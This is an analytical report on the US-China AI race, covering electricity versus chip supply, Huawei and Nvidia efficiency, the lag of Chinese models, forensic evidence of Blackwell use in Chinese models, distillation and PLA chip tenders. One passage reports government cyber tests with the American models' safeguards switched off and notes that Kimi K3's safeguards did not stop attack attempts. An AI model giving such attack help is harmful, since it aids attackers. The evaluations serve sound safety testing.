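A quick connection is worth much more than cheap electricity. If a $40,000 Nvidia chip loses its value evenly over four years, each year without power costs its owner $10,000. Paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10 would cost only about $7,000 over the chip's life. An American developer should therefore be willing to pay double for power that arrives eight or nine months sooner, which explains the interest in expensive on-site gas power. Chinese companies rarely face this choice, because they can usually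 connect their chips as soon as they have them.

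## Can China's electricity make up for its shortage of chips?

China's electricity probably can't make up for its shortage of chips before the 2030s. The country could power 26 times as many AI chips as Huawei will make in 2026, but its factories can't make that many. American companies can get more computing out of scarce electricity by buying better chips. Even so, some of the best-known people in the industry think electricity will decide the contest.

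### The argument that power decides the race

Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres in the United States, argued at Davos in January 2026 that electrical power is "the limiting factor for AI deployment", according to The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk*. He said companies would soon make more chips than they could power, except in China. On a podcast, he predicted that China would "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute", as People's Daily Online's *China will 'far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute'* reports.

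Musk argues that chip production is growing faster than power supply, so electricity will run short before chips do, and the country with the most electricity will run the most chips. This is true only if China can get the chips, and Musk said only that it would "figure out the chips". Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, thought Musk was generalising from bottlenecks in his own American projects.

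Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described AI in December 2025 as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and chips, infrastructure, models and applications above it. He said China had twice as much energy as the United States. A month earlier he had predicted that China would win the AI race, partly because companies there can secure power more easily. Fortune's *Is China about to win the AI race* (2025) reports that he then revised this to say China was "nanoseconds behind America", and notes that he may have had a vested interest. He was lobbying to sell chips to China at the time, and the case for restricting sales is weaker if China will win anyway.

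OpenAI has warned Washington of an "electron gap" with China, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US*. The company wants faster approval for new power plants, which it needs for its own data centres.

Chinese state media present electricity as an answer to the export controls. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026), in China Daily, cites Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, who thinks cheap power may provide "a critical workaround" to the chip sanctions. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), in the Global Times, calls electricity Washington's "shortest stave", meaning the weakness that limits the whole.

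Li's main example is the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, which the newspaper calls China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI chips. If those chips are as good as Huawei's average 2026 chip, the cluster is equivalent to about 59,000 H100s. Nvidia makes slightly more than that every day. By Li's own analogy, in which the shortest stave limits what a barrel can hold, chips are China's main constraint.

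Investors have made this argument too. Chris Wood, head of equity research at the investment bank Jefferies, said China had "basically unlimited access to cheap energy" (Gordon (2026), in *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race*). The economist Andy Xie argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies will compete on the price of their services, which depends on electricity (Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*).

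Baidu's finance chief, Henry He, gave prices that can be used to test Xie's claim. Power can cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in western China, 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai and 40 cents in some parts of the United States. An Nvidia chip bought for $40,000 and run for four years on 40-cent power would cost about $68,000 in total. Matching it would take 3.2 Ascend 910Cs, which would cost about $72,000 at $20,000 each and on 5-cent power. Even at the power prices that most favor China, the Nvidia chip would cost slightly less.

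He also said that power can make up about 35% of the cost of inference. That fits Beijing prices, at which four years of electricity would be about 40% of an Ascend's combined cost, compared with about 12% in the west.

### Bernstein's forecast for 2035

The broker Bernstein has put numbers on the case for electricity. According to a market-news summary, *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, it estimates that China has about 5 zettaFLOP/s of AI computing power and the United States about 35 (a zettaFLOP/s is a million petaFLOP/s). Bernstein thinks China could draw level by 2035. If power shortages hold the United States back, China could have more than three times as much. The forecast assumes that:

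- China keeps adding more than 500 GW of generating capacity a year.
- Chinese investment in AI data centres could reach nearly $1 trillion.
- Chinese chips, now about 25% as power-efficient as American ones, improve to more than 50% by 2035.
- Export controls and China's limited access to advanced tools don't stop it from making the chips. Bernstein treats both as serious risks.

China's computing power would have to grow about 24% faster than America's every year to close a sevenfold gap in nine years. China seems able to supply the power for that. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 32 GW shortfall implies that American data centres will get about 62 GW of the 94 GW they need through 2028. If American computing stopped growing there and Chinese chips were half as efficient, China would need 124 GW to match it and 372 GW to have three times as much. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about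 400 GW to spare by 2030, and a threefold lead would use nearly all of it.

The investment looks small next to American spending. If the $1 trillion is a total to 2035, it comes to about $111 billion a year. Goldman projected that four big Chinese technology companies would spend about $102 billion in 2026 and five American ones about $764 billion, according to the investor and commentator Shayne Heffernan (Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*). At that rate, the American companies would spend $1 trillion in about 16 months. Reuters reported that Bernstein's own analysts expected Chinese firms' AI spending to reach only $147 billion in 2027, and found that China had lagged the United States in bringing computing power online despite its cheaper electricity.

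### Chips and gigawatts needed to match Nvidia

How much electricity would China need to match Nvidia's output using Huawei's chips? CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts for 384 chips, or 1.46 kilowatts for each Ascend 910C. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, gives about 100 kilowatts for Huawei's new cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs, or 1.56 kilowatts each. If the 950PR, which uses the same processor, draws as much as the 950DT, Epoch AI's production estimates give:

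- Power for Huawei's 2026 chips: 430,000 × 1.46 kW + 1,070,000 × 1.56 kW ≈ 2.3 GW
- Nvidia's output relative to Huawei's: 23 million ÷ 880,000 H100-equivalents ≈ 26
- Huawei chips needed to match Nvidia: 1.5 million × 26 ≈ 39 million
- Power for those chips: 2.3 GW × 26 ≈ 60 GW

Cooling might add a fifth, bringing the total to 72 GW, about a fifth of the firm capacity China seems to have to spare. Running all year, that would use about 630 terawatt-hours. China's total demand grows by roughly that much each year, so supplying it would be a large but ordinary project for the Chinese grid.

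China cannot make the 39 million chips. The immediate obstacle is a shortage of memory, but ending that shortage wouldn't be enough. SemiAnalysis estimates that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made about four million H100-equivalents this year, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's output.

The number of Huawei chips needed to match Nvidia's output depends on how one measures a chip, but in every case China has enough electricity and too few chips. By memory bandwidth, Nvidia's output is only 18 or 19 times Huawei's, so matching it would take about 28 million Huawei chips and 43 GW. If instead Huawei's chips all fell as far short of their rated speed as the 910C did in DeepSeek's test, the figures would rise to 52 million chips and 80 GW.

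Heffernan, who believes energy will settle the contest, concedes that chips are the strongest objection to his view. He replies that "China's energy is waiting for its chips" and points to data centres in western China running at 20% to 30% of capacity. By his estimate, all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 will use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. But this idle capacity is evidence against his view, because a country with empty data centres and spare power gains little from more of either.

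### How better chips stretch scarce power

American companies can make the opposite trade, using more efficient chips to do more work with the same supply when electricity is short. The table uses ratings that Heffernan collected from Huawei, Nvidia and SemiAnalysis, and the last column applies them to 10 GW of power. Huawei and Nvidia measure power differently, so small differences mean little.

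| System | 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | Power (kW) | PetaFLOP/s per kW | H100-equivalents on 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 300 | 559 | 0.54 | 5.4 million |
| Huawei 64-chip cabinet (950DT) | 31.1 | About 100 | 0.31 | 3.1 million |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) | 180 | 145 | 1.24 | 12.6 million |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 288 | 180–220 | 1.3–1.6 | 13–16 million |

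Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, but the chips' rated speeds account for only part of that gain. Rubin's rated performance per kilowatt is 6% to 29% higher than Blackwell's on 16-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers, which many models now use, it is 2.3 to 2.8 times as high, assuming that Blackwell runs them twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Any further gain would have to come from still shorter numbers, faster memory or better software, so the 5.4 figure probably applies to some inference work and not to training in general.

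Even the smaller gain could offset much of the American power shortage. Companies need chips about 1.5 times as efficient to do 94 GW of planned computing on 62 GW. Rubin achieves that gain on 8-bit work but not on 16-bit work. Developers have probably counted on some of this improvement already, so it won't remove the whole shortage.

The table also undermines Bernstein's assumption that Huawei will double its relative efficiency from 25%. CloudMatrix gets 43% as much computing from each kilowatt as Nvidia's Blackwell rack. The newer 950DT cabinet gets only 19% to 24% as much as Rubin on 16-bit numbers, and about a tenth as much on 8-bit numbers. The 25% starting point is therefore about right or slightly generous, but Huawei's relative efficiency has been falling. Huawei would have to double it on a manufacturing process that Epoch expects to stay half as dense as TSMC's.

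Power shortages in America would have to keep about 96% of Nvidia's chips switched off before Huawei's production drew level. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips need between 12 and 18 GW, at 2 to 3 kilowatts each. A twenty-sixth of them would match the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output, and would need 0.5 to 0.7 GW. Even after Morgan Stanley's estimated shortfall, American data centres would get about 15 GW of new power a year.

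The threshold rises if Huawei makes more chips. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Rubin racks with the same 8-bit speed would need about 3 to 6 GW, so China would match the United States that year only if the United States were limited to between a fifth and two-fifths of 15 GW. By then, American companies should have better chips than Rubin.

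### Installed chips and yearly output

The 26-fold gap is between two companies' annual output. The gap in installed chips between the United States and China is smaller, because China has also bought, smuggled and stockpiled foreign technology. It is sevenfold by Bernstein's figures. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, a gap of about fivefold. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the gap at roughly tenfold.

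China's official count of its computing power is lower than Bernstein's. The industry ministry reported 1,882 exaFLOP/s, or about 1.9 zettaFLOP/s, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). If the ministry and Bernstein counted the same way, the American lead would be nearly 19-fold. The headline's figure of 6,000 comes from a comparison with the Top500 list of supercomputers. That list includes only machines whose owners submit them and ranks them by their speed on 64-bit arithmetic, so the comparison is poor evidence of a hidden Chinese reserve.

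Yearly output determines how the gap in installed computing power will change, and China doesn't appear to be catching up. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC expected China's computing power to grow about 39% a year, from 1,037 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 to 2,782 by 2028. If half of Nvidia's 2026 output stays in the United States, it will add about a third to Bernstein's figure for American computing power, and Google's chips would add more. Both countries are growing at roughly the same rate, while Bernstein's forecast requires China to grow 24% faster.

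At Huawei's 2026 production rate, China would need 34 years just to add the 30 zettaFLOP/s that separate it from the United States today. Huawei won't stay at that rate, but the figure shows that Bernstein's forecast depends heavily on chip factories and little on power stations.

These counts generally count chips by location, so they leave out what Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere, which may be a quarter of the computing power they use. These rented chips narrow the gap in practice, but they run on foreign electricity, so China's surplus doesn't help power them.

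### When electricity could become decisive

China would need far more chips before its electricity could decide its contest with the United States. It would need fewer if the United States ran short of power or if American chips improved more slowly. Published forecasts give rough dates for all three developments.

Epoch expects China to make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Its optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Huawei's output doubles roughly every year, which would still bring it to only 52% to 78% of Nvidia's current output. Matching what Nvidia makes in the same year would take longer, so the early 2030s are the earliest plausible date and 2035 is a safer estimate.

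A Morgan Stanley forecast seems to point to a much earlier date, with China's self-sufficiency in AI processors rising from 34% in 2024 to about 82% in 2027, according to People's Daily Online. But Chinese factories can meet only about 8% of the country's demand for advanced AI chips, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Heffernan cites. The two percentages are probably shares of different totals. A country's self-sufficiency can rise because it buys fewer foreign chips, so Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia raise the Chinese share of the market even if Chinese factories make no more chips.

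**American power shortages** should start to matter first. The shortfall Morgan Stanley forecasts would arrive by 2028 and could more than double the year after. The grid operator PJM, which serves 13 states, bought 6,831 megawatts less capacity than it needed in its auction for 2028–29, according to Heffernan. BloombergNEF expects effective shortages in some American markets by 2030. Power already limits some developers. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told The Business Times that what sets their pace is "not chip availability, it's availability of power".

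Musk made the stronger prediction that chip supply might exceed the electricity available to run the chips as early as 2026. Some sites have waited for electricity, but Nvidia still can't fill all its orders, and manufacturers are short of memory and advanced packaging. A power shortage that slows construction is also much less severe than one that would keep 96% of new chips switched off.

There is an early hint that progress in American chips is slowing. Epoch's median estimate for Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia has reportedly delayed to 2028, is 38 petaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, only slightly more than Rubin. Nvidia is also considering putting less high-bandwidth memory on each chip because it is scarce and expensive. But Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, is also due in 2028, with stacked processors made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind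 until at least 2030. Even if Nvidia stopped improving its chips now, Huawei would not approach the B200, a chip from 2024, until late 2028.

Bernstein's date of 2035 is therefore possible, but the threefold Chinese lead it projects would require nearly everything to go in China's favor at once. Heffernan argues that Beijing will pay whatever Chinese computing costs. He may be right, but subsidies can't buy working HBM while nobody in China can make it in quantity.

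### Taking the chips to the power

American companies can run their chips abroad, which the usual comparison of national grids leaves out. Chips are much easier to move between countries than electricity. The Straits Times reports that both American and Chinese companies are expanding in South-East Asia, partly for the power. Morgan Stanley expects 14 GW of American demand to move to Asia by 2030, which would cover a little under half of the 32 GW shortfall.

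The November 2026 rule on remote access favours American companies because it largely exempts their own data centres in the region from the new licence requirement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that the measures would make it harder for China to get advanced GPUs. The United Arab Emirates, which has plenty of energy, is open to certain organisations that Washington has approved in advance.

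In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, written for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judged that China leads in energy and that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Countries that share chips and data centres can also share power, so China's lead in energy over the United States alone overstates its lead over the group.

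China's electricity surplus makes foreign chips more valuable to it, because new data centres there seldom wait for a grid connection. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were in Hong Kong, they would add computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output, and the grid could power them almost immediately.

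## Do Chinese AI models still lag, and is hardware the reason?

Chinese models still trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months, depending on who measures and how. A shortage of computing power is probably the main reason they haven't caught up, though American companies also have far more money. The gap has stayed small because Chinese developers train efficiently, learn from the outputs of American models and still get hold of some of Nvidia's best chips.

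### How analysts measure the gap

Most analysts measure the gap in months, by counting how long ago American companies moved past the level the best Chinese model has just reached. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. American companies built every model that led the index in that period.

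For example, Kimi K2.6, released by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google had passed that score in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. The gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and widens again until the next one, so measuring on release day will show a smaller gap than usual. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

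Epoch AI has a newer figure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by four months on average. But Epoch counted a model as level with an older one if it had roughly a 5% chance of being better. When Epoch required a higher score, the gap was six months. The two groups were also eight index points apart, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year.

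The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading models. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

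The size of the gap depends heavily on the test:

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public set) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Software engineering | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released two months earlier. This differs from CAISI's figure partly because older tests have become too easy to separate the best models. Developers can also tune their models for public tests, but not for questions they haven't seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead, but it chose its tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

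Epoch also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and it notes that American companies don't always release their best models. For both reasons, the four-month figure probably understates the lag.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China has caught up

The strongest evidence so far that the gap had closed came from Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it came first in a ranking of front-end code (the part of a website that users see), scoring 1,679 against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in a broader ranking of text it beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Both rankings are based on which answers people prefer.

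On harder tests, though, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. It solved about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's most difficult tier, where the best American models solved close to 90%. British and American government testers also measured its hacking ability, using 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on this test, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

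The testers had turned off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. An ordinary attacker might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the model was at least four months behind and probably six. The LessWrong estimate has held up better, given the maths and hacking results and the model's fall to ninth place within two months.

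By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which accounts for some of that gap. The article also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article's headline figure of nine months is an estimate of how far the gap could grow if American companies stop others from copying their models' outputs.

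### Which chips trained the leading models

Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western chips, according to Epoch AI. Evidence on recent models is less complete because many developers no longer disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of which chips were used to train over 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform, which hosts models from around the world. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) gives a best guess that Chinese companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the main exception.

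The dispute is over whether Chinese companies used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had done so, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The Information's unnamed sources said the chips passed inspection in data centres abroad before smugglers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. In February a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, according to Deccan Herald's *China’s DeepSeek Trains AI on Nvidia Blackwell Chip Despite US Export Ban*. The official didn't explain how the government got this information, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips' use. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond.

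In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a group called Unemployment Labs, published technical evidence that others can check. He identified Blackwell traces in six open-weight models: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax's M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* and Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* describe the method:

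1. Before training, developers fill a model with random numbers. An algorithm called Philox generates these from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence.
2. A GPU divides this work among its processor cores, so the place where each number ends up depends on how many cores the chip has. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores of the relevant kind, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.
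3. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost untouched.
4. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip for any that reproduced the untouched numbers.

He tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. In a test on real chips, a B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows he had selected from V4-Flash's weights, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them. The B300's close match is very unlikely to be chance.

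The method identifies only the hardware that generated the starting numbers. DePue's claim that the four companies "are using that hardware to create their AI models", quoted by Claburn in *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*, goes slightly further than his evidence, because a company could start a model on Blackwells and train it on something else. It would have little reason to, though, and his claim is the most natural reading of the evidence. The method also can't show where the chips are or who owns them. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that they could be in a data centre abroad, and using them there would not necessarily have broken US law.

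Outside checks are also incomplete. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he didn't name them. An analysis two days after publication found that his public code left out V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. None of the four Chinese companies appears to have answered him publicly.

DePue estimates that Kimi K3 and V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, and that some of these clusters cost $200 million to $300 million. At his price of $70,000 per chip, that would buy roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips. Running 3,600 of them for 75 days at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, four times Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January. Moonshot may have narrowed the gap in July partly by using far more computing power.

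Other Chinese companies have built models without Blackwells. The latest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun carry traces of Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H800 that Nvidia once sold legally in China. His method can't identify which Hopper chip was used.

If DePue is right, the controls failed to keep Nvidia's best chips away from several leading Chinese developers. The small gap would then be poor evidence that China can do without American hardware, because the companies that came closest to the frontier were using it.

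### Signs that computing power is scarce

DeepSeek has been unusually open about its chip shortage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In their late 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek's researchers admitted that it had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because they had used less computation to train it, and they planned to fix this with more computing power. Because they named a specific weakness and a plausible remedy, the shortage seems less likely to be just an excuse.

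Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips after reportedly failing to train R2 on Huawei's, and Huawei's price increase for the 950DT also suggests that chips are scarce.

The November 2026 rule on remote access may soon provide a clearer test. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If both are accurate, Chinese companies had been using a lot of rented computing power and can't easily replace it. But the reports appeared only days after the rule took effect, and releases can be delayed for other reasons.

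Evidence that Chinese companies ration their services is weaker. In a comment on the website of Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, a reader claims, without giving a source, that developers regularly hit DeepSeek's usage limits and that Z.ai has restricted sign-ups. DeepSeek's prices don't suggest a severe shortage either. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. But V4 Pro's weights are public, so DeepSeek can't raise its price far without losing customers to other companies that run the same model.

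Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training its next model, V5, in 2027. If V5 arrives on time and keeps pace with American models, the case that American hardware is essential will be much weaker. Most other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for training.

### Why the gap is small

Chinese developers get a lot out of each chip. Epoch's estimates of the number of operations used to train some well-known models show how much:

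| Model | Country | Release | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
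| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the operations that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model came out three months after GPT-5 and scored only five points lower. Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese companies pursue such efficiency "largely out of necessity" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). The techniques he mentions include mixture-of-experts designs, sparse attention, in which a model compares each word with only some of the others, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely.

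American companies have these efficiency methods too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about as many operations as the Chinese models and scored one point more than DeepSeek-V3.1, which came out the same month. A developer with the same methods and more chips can run more experiments and train a larger model. Efficiency therefore limits the lead the controls can produce, but chips still matter.

A second explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency called the practice aggressive and malicious,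 according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress depends on it. Chan calls the campaigns serious but thinks they can improve a model only so far, and points to original research that American scientists recognise.

Distillation weakens the case for relying on chip controls alone, since a Chinese company can get some of the benefit of American computing power without buying a chip. It is also consistent with Chinese models continuing to lag, because a company can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, a month before the US government restricted remote access. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, analysts will struggle to tell which measure caused it.

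Open publication helps Chinese companies learn from one another. Z.ai, for instance, adopted DeepSeek's version of sparse attention. Hardware export controls don't prevent this, but American companies can also read the papers and download the models. Open publication probably helps developers who are behind more than those in front, which would keep the gap small without closing it.

### Money, talent and data

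Chan blames the chip shortage on both export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

Spending alone might explain much of the gap in computing power. Goldman Sachs projects that five American companies will spend about seven and a half times as much as four Chinese ones in 2026. That ratio is in line with most estimates of the American lead in installed computing power, so a gap of about that size would exist even if both sides could buy the same chips at the same price.

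But Chinese spending is low partly because of the controls. A company won't budget for chips it can't buy, and investors have less reason to fund a developer that can't get hardware. At $25,000 each, the 3.4 million chips that American sellers applied to send to China in one half-year would cost $85 billion, most of what Goldman expected the four Chinese companies to spend all year. Even if the applications were inflated, Chinese companies would probably have bought many more chips than they received. Their smaller budgets may explain part of the gap, but they don't undermine the claim that lifting the controls would narrow it.

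A shortage of talent is a much less convincing explanation. Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, though some of them work in the United States. Data is harder to judge because companies with closed models rarely disclose what they trained on. Chinese companies' interest in distillation suggests that they want better training examples than they have, and more chips would only partly provide them.

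### The best model and the number of users it can serve

The lag in months doesn't measure how many users each country can serve. A developer trains a model once but needs more computing power for each additional user. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use much more computing power than a chatbot answering a person's occasional questions.

At the speed Huawei's researchers measured with DeepSeek's R1, one Ascend 910C could serve about 97 users or agents at once, at 20 tokens a second each. Huawei's 2026 chips have the combined memory bandwidth of about 1.1 million H100s, and an H100's bandwidth is close to a 910C's, so by a rough estimate they could serve about 100 million users or agents at once. Nvidia's 2026 output could serve nearly two billion. The real numbers would be far lower, because companies also need chips to read prompts, train models and run models larger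 than R1. If half of Nvidia's output stays in the United States, American companies would add about nine times as much capacity as Huawei does.

A small lag at the frontier matters most for tasks that only the newest models can do, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. For routine work that older models already do well, the number of agents matters more. A Chinese company might accept a model six months behind if it could run enough copies, but the chip shortage also limits how many it can run.

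Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about building the first human-level AI than about spreading the technology through factories, hospitals and government. That takes a lot of computing power for inference, so the controls may hurt Beijing's plans more than the model rankings suggest. Open weights help Chinese models spread abroad because foreign companies can run them on their own chips. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. But this doesn't add to the computing power available to users in China.

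The Institute for Progress expects a larger lead in computing power to let American companies train better models and run more capable agents. It calculated that unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how widely companies use 4-bit numbers. At 1.2 times, American companies could run only slightly more agents than Chinese companies, even if American models stayed several months ahead.

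The number of agents could also start to affect how quickly the best models improve. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, among the ways Americans hope to widen their lead. A company with nine times as many chips could assign many more agents to its research and run more of the experiments they propose. In that case, China's shortage of chips for running models would also slow its progress in improving them.

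## Have the controls kept AI chips from China's military?

The controls haven't kept American AI chips from China's military, though they have made the chips harder and more expensive to get. Procurement records show the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the universities that work for it seeking restricted Nvidia chips year after year, usually a few at a time, which is enough for many military uses. The controls may still hold the PLA back indirectly, by slowing the civilian companies whose models it uses.

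### Requests in military tenders

The PLA publishes many purchases as tenders, which describe what a unit wants and invite companies to bid. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) is the largest study of its requests for chips. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, collected more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for the study. More than 540 name a particular accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

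The buyers come from every major branch of the PLA. One Cyberspace Force unit wanted A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Other buyers work on war games and simulations of nuclear explosions, according to Tom's Hardware.

The title of WireScreen's study claims that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips. John Costello, a former White House cyber official who wrote the study, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping China's military (Thubron, *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*). But The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, points out that the records don't show whether controlled chips ultimately reached the military. A tender shows that a unit wanted a chip, and a contract award shows that a supplier promised one. WireScreen also found failed tenders and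 supplier shortages. Some of the 540 requests may predate the controls, since the records begin three years before October 2022.

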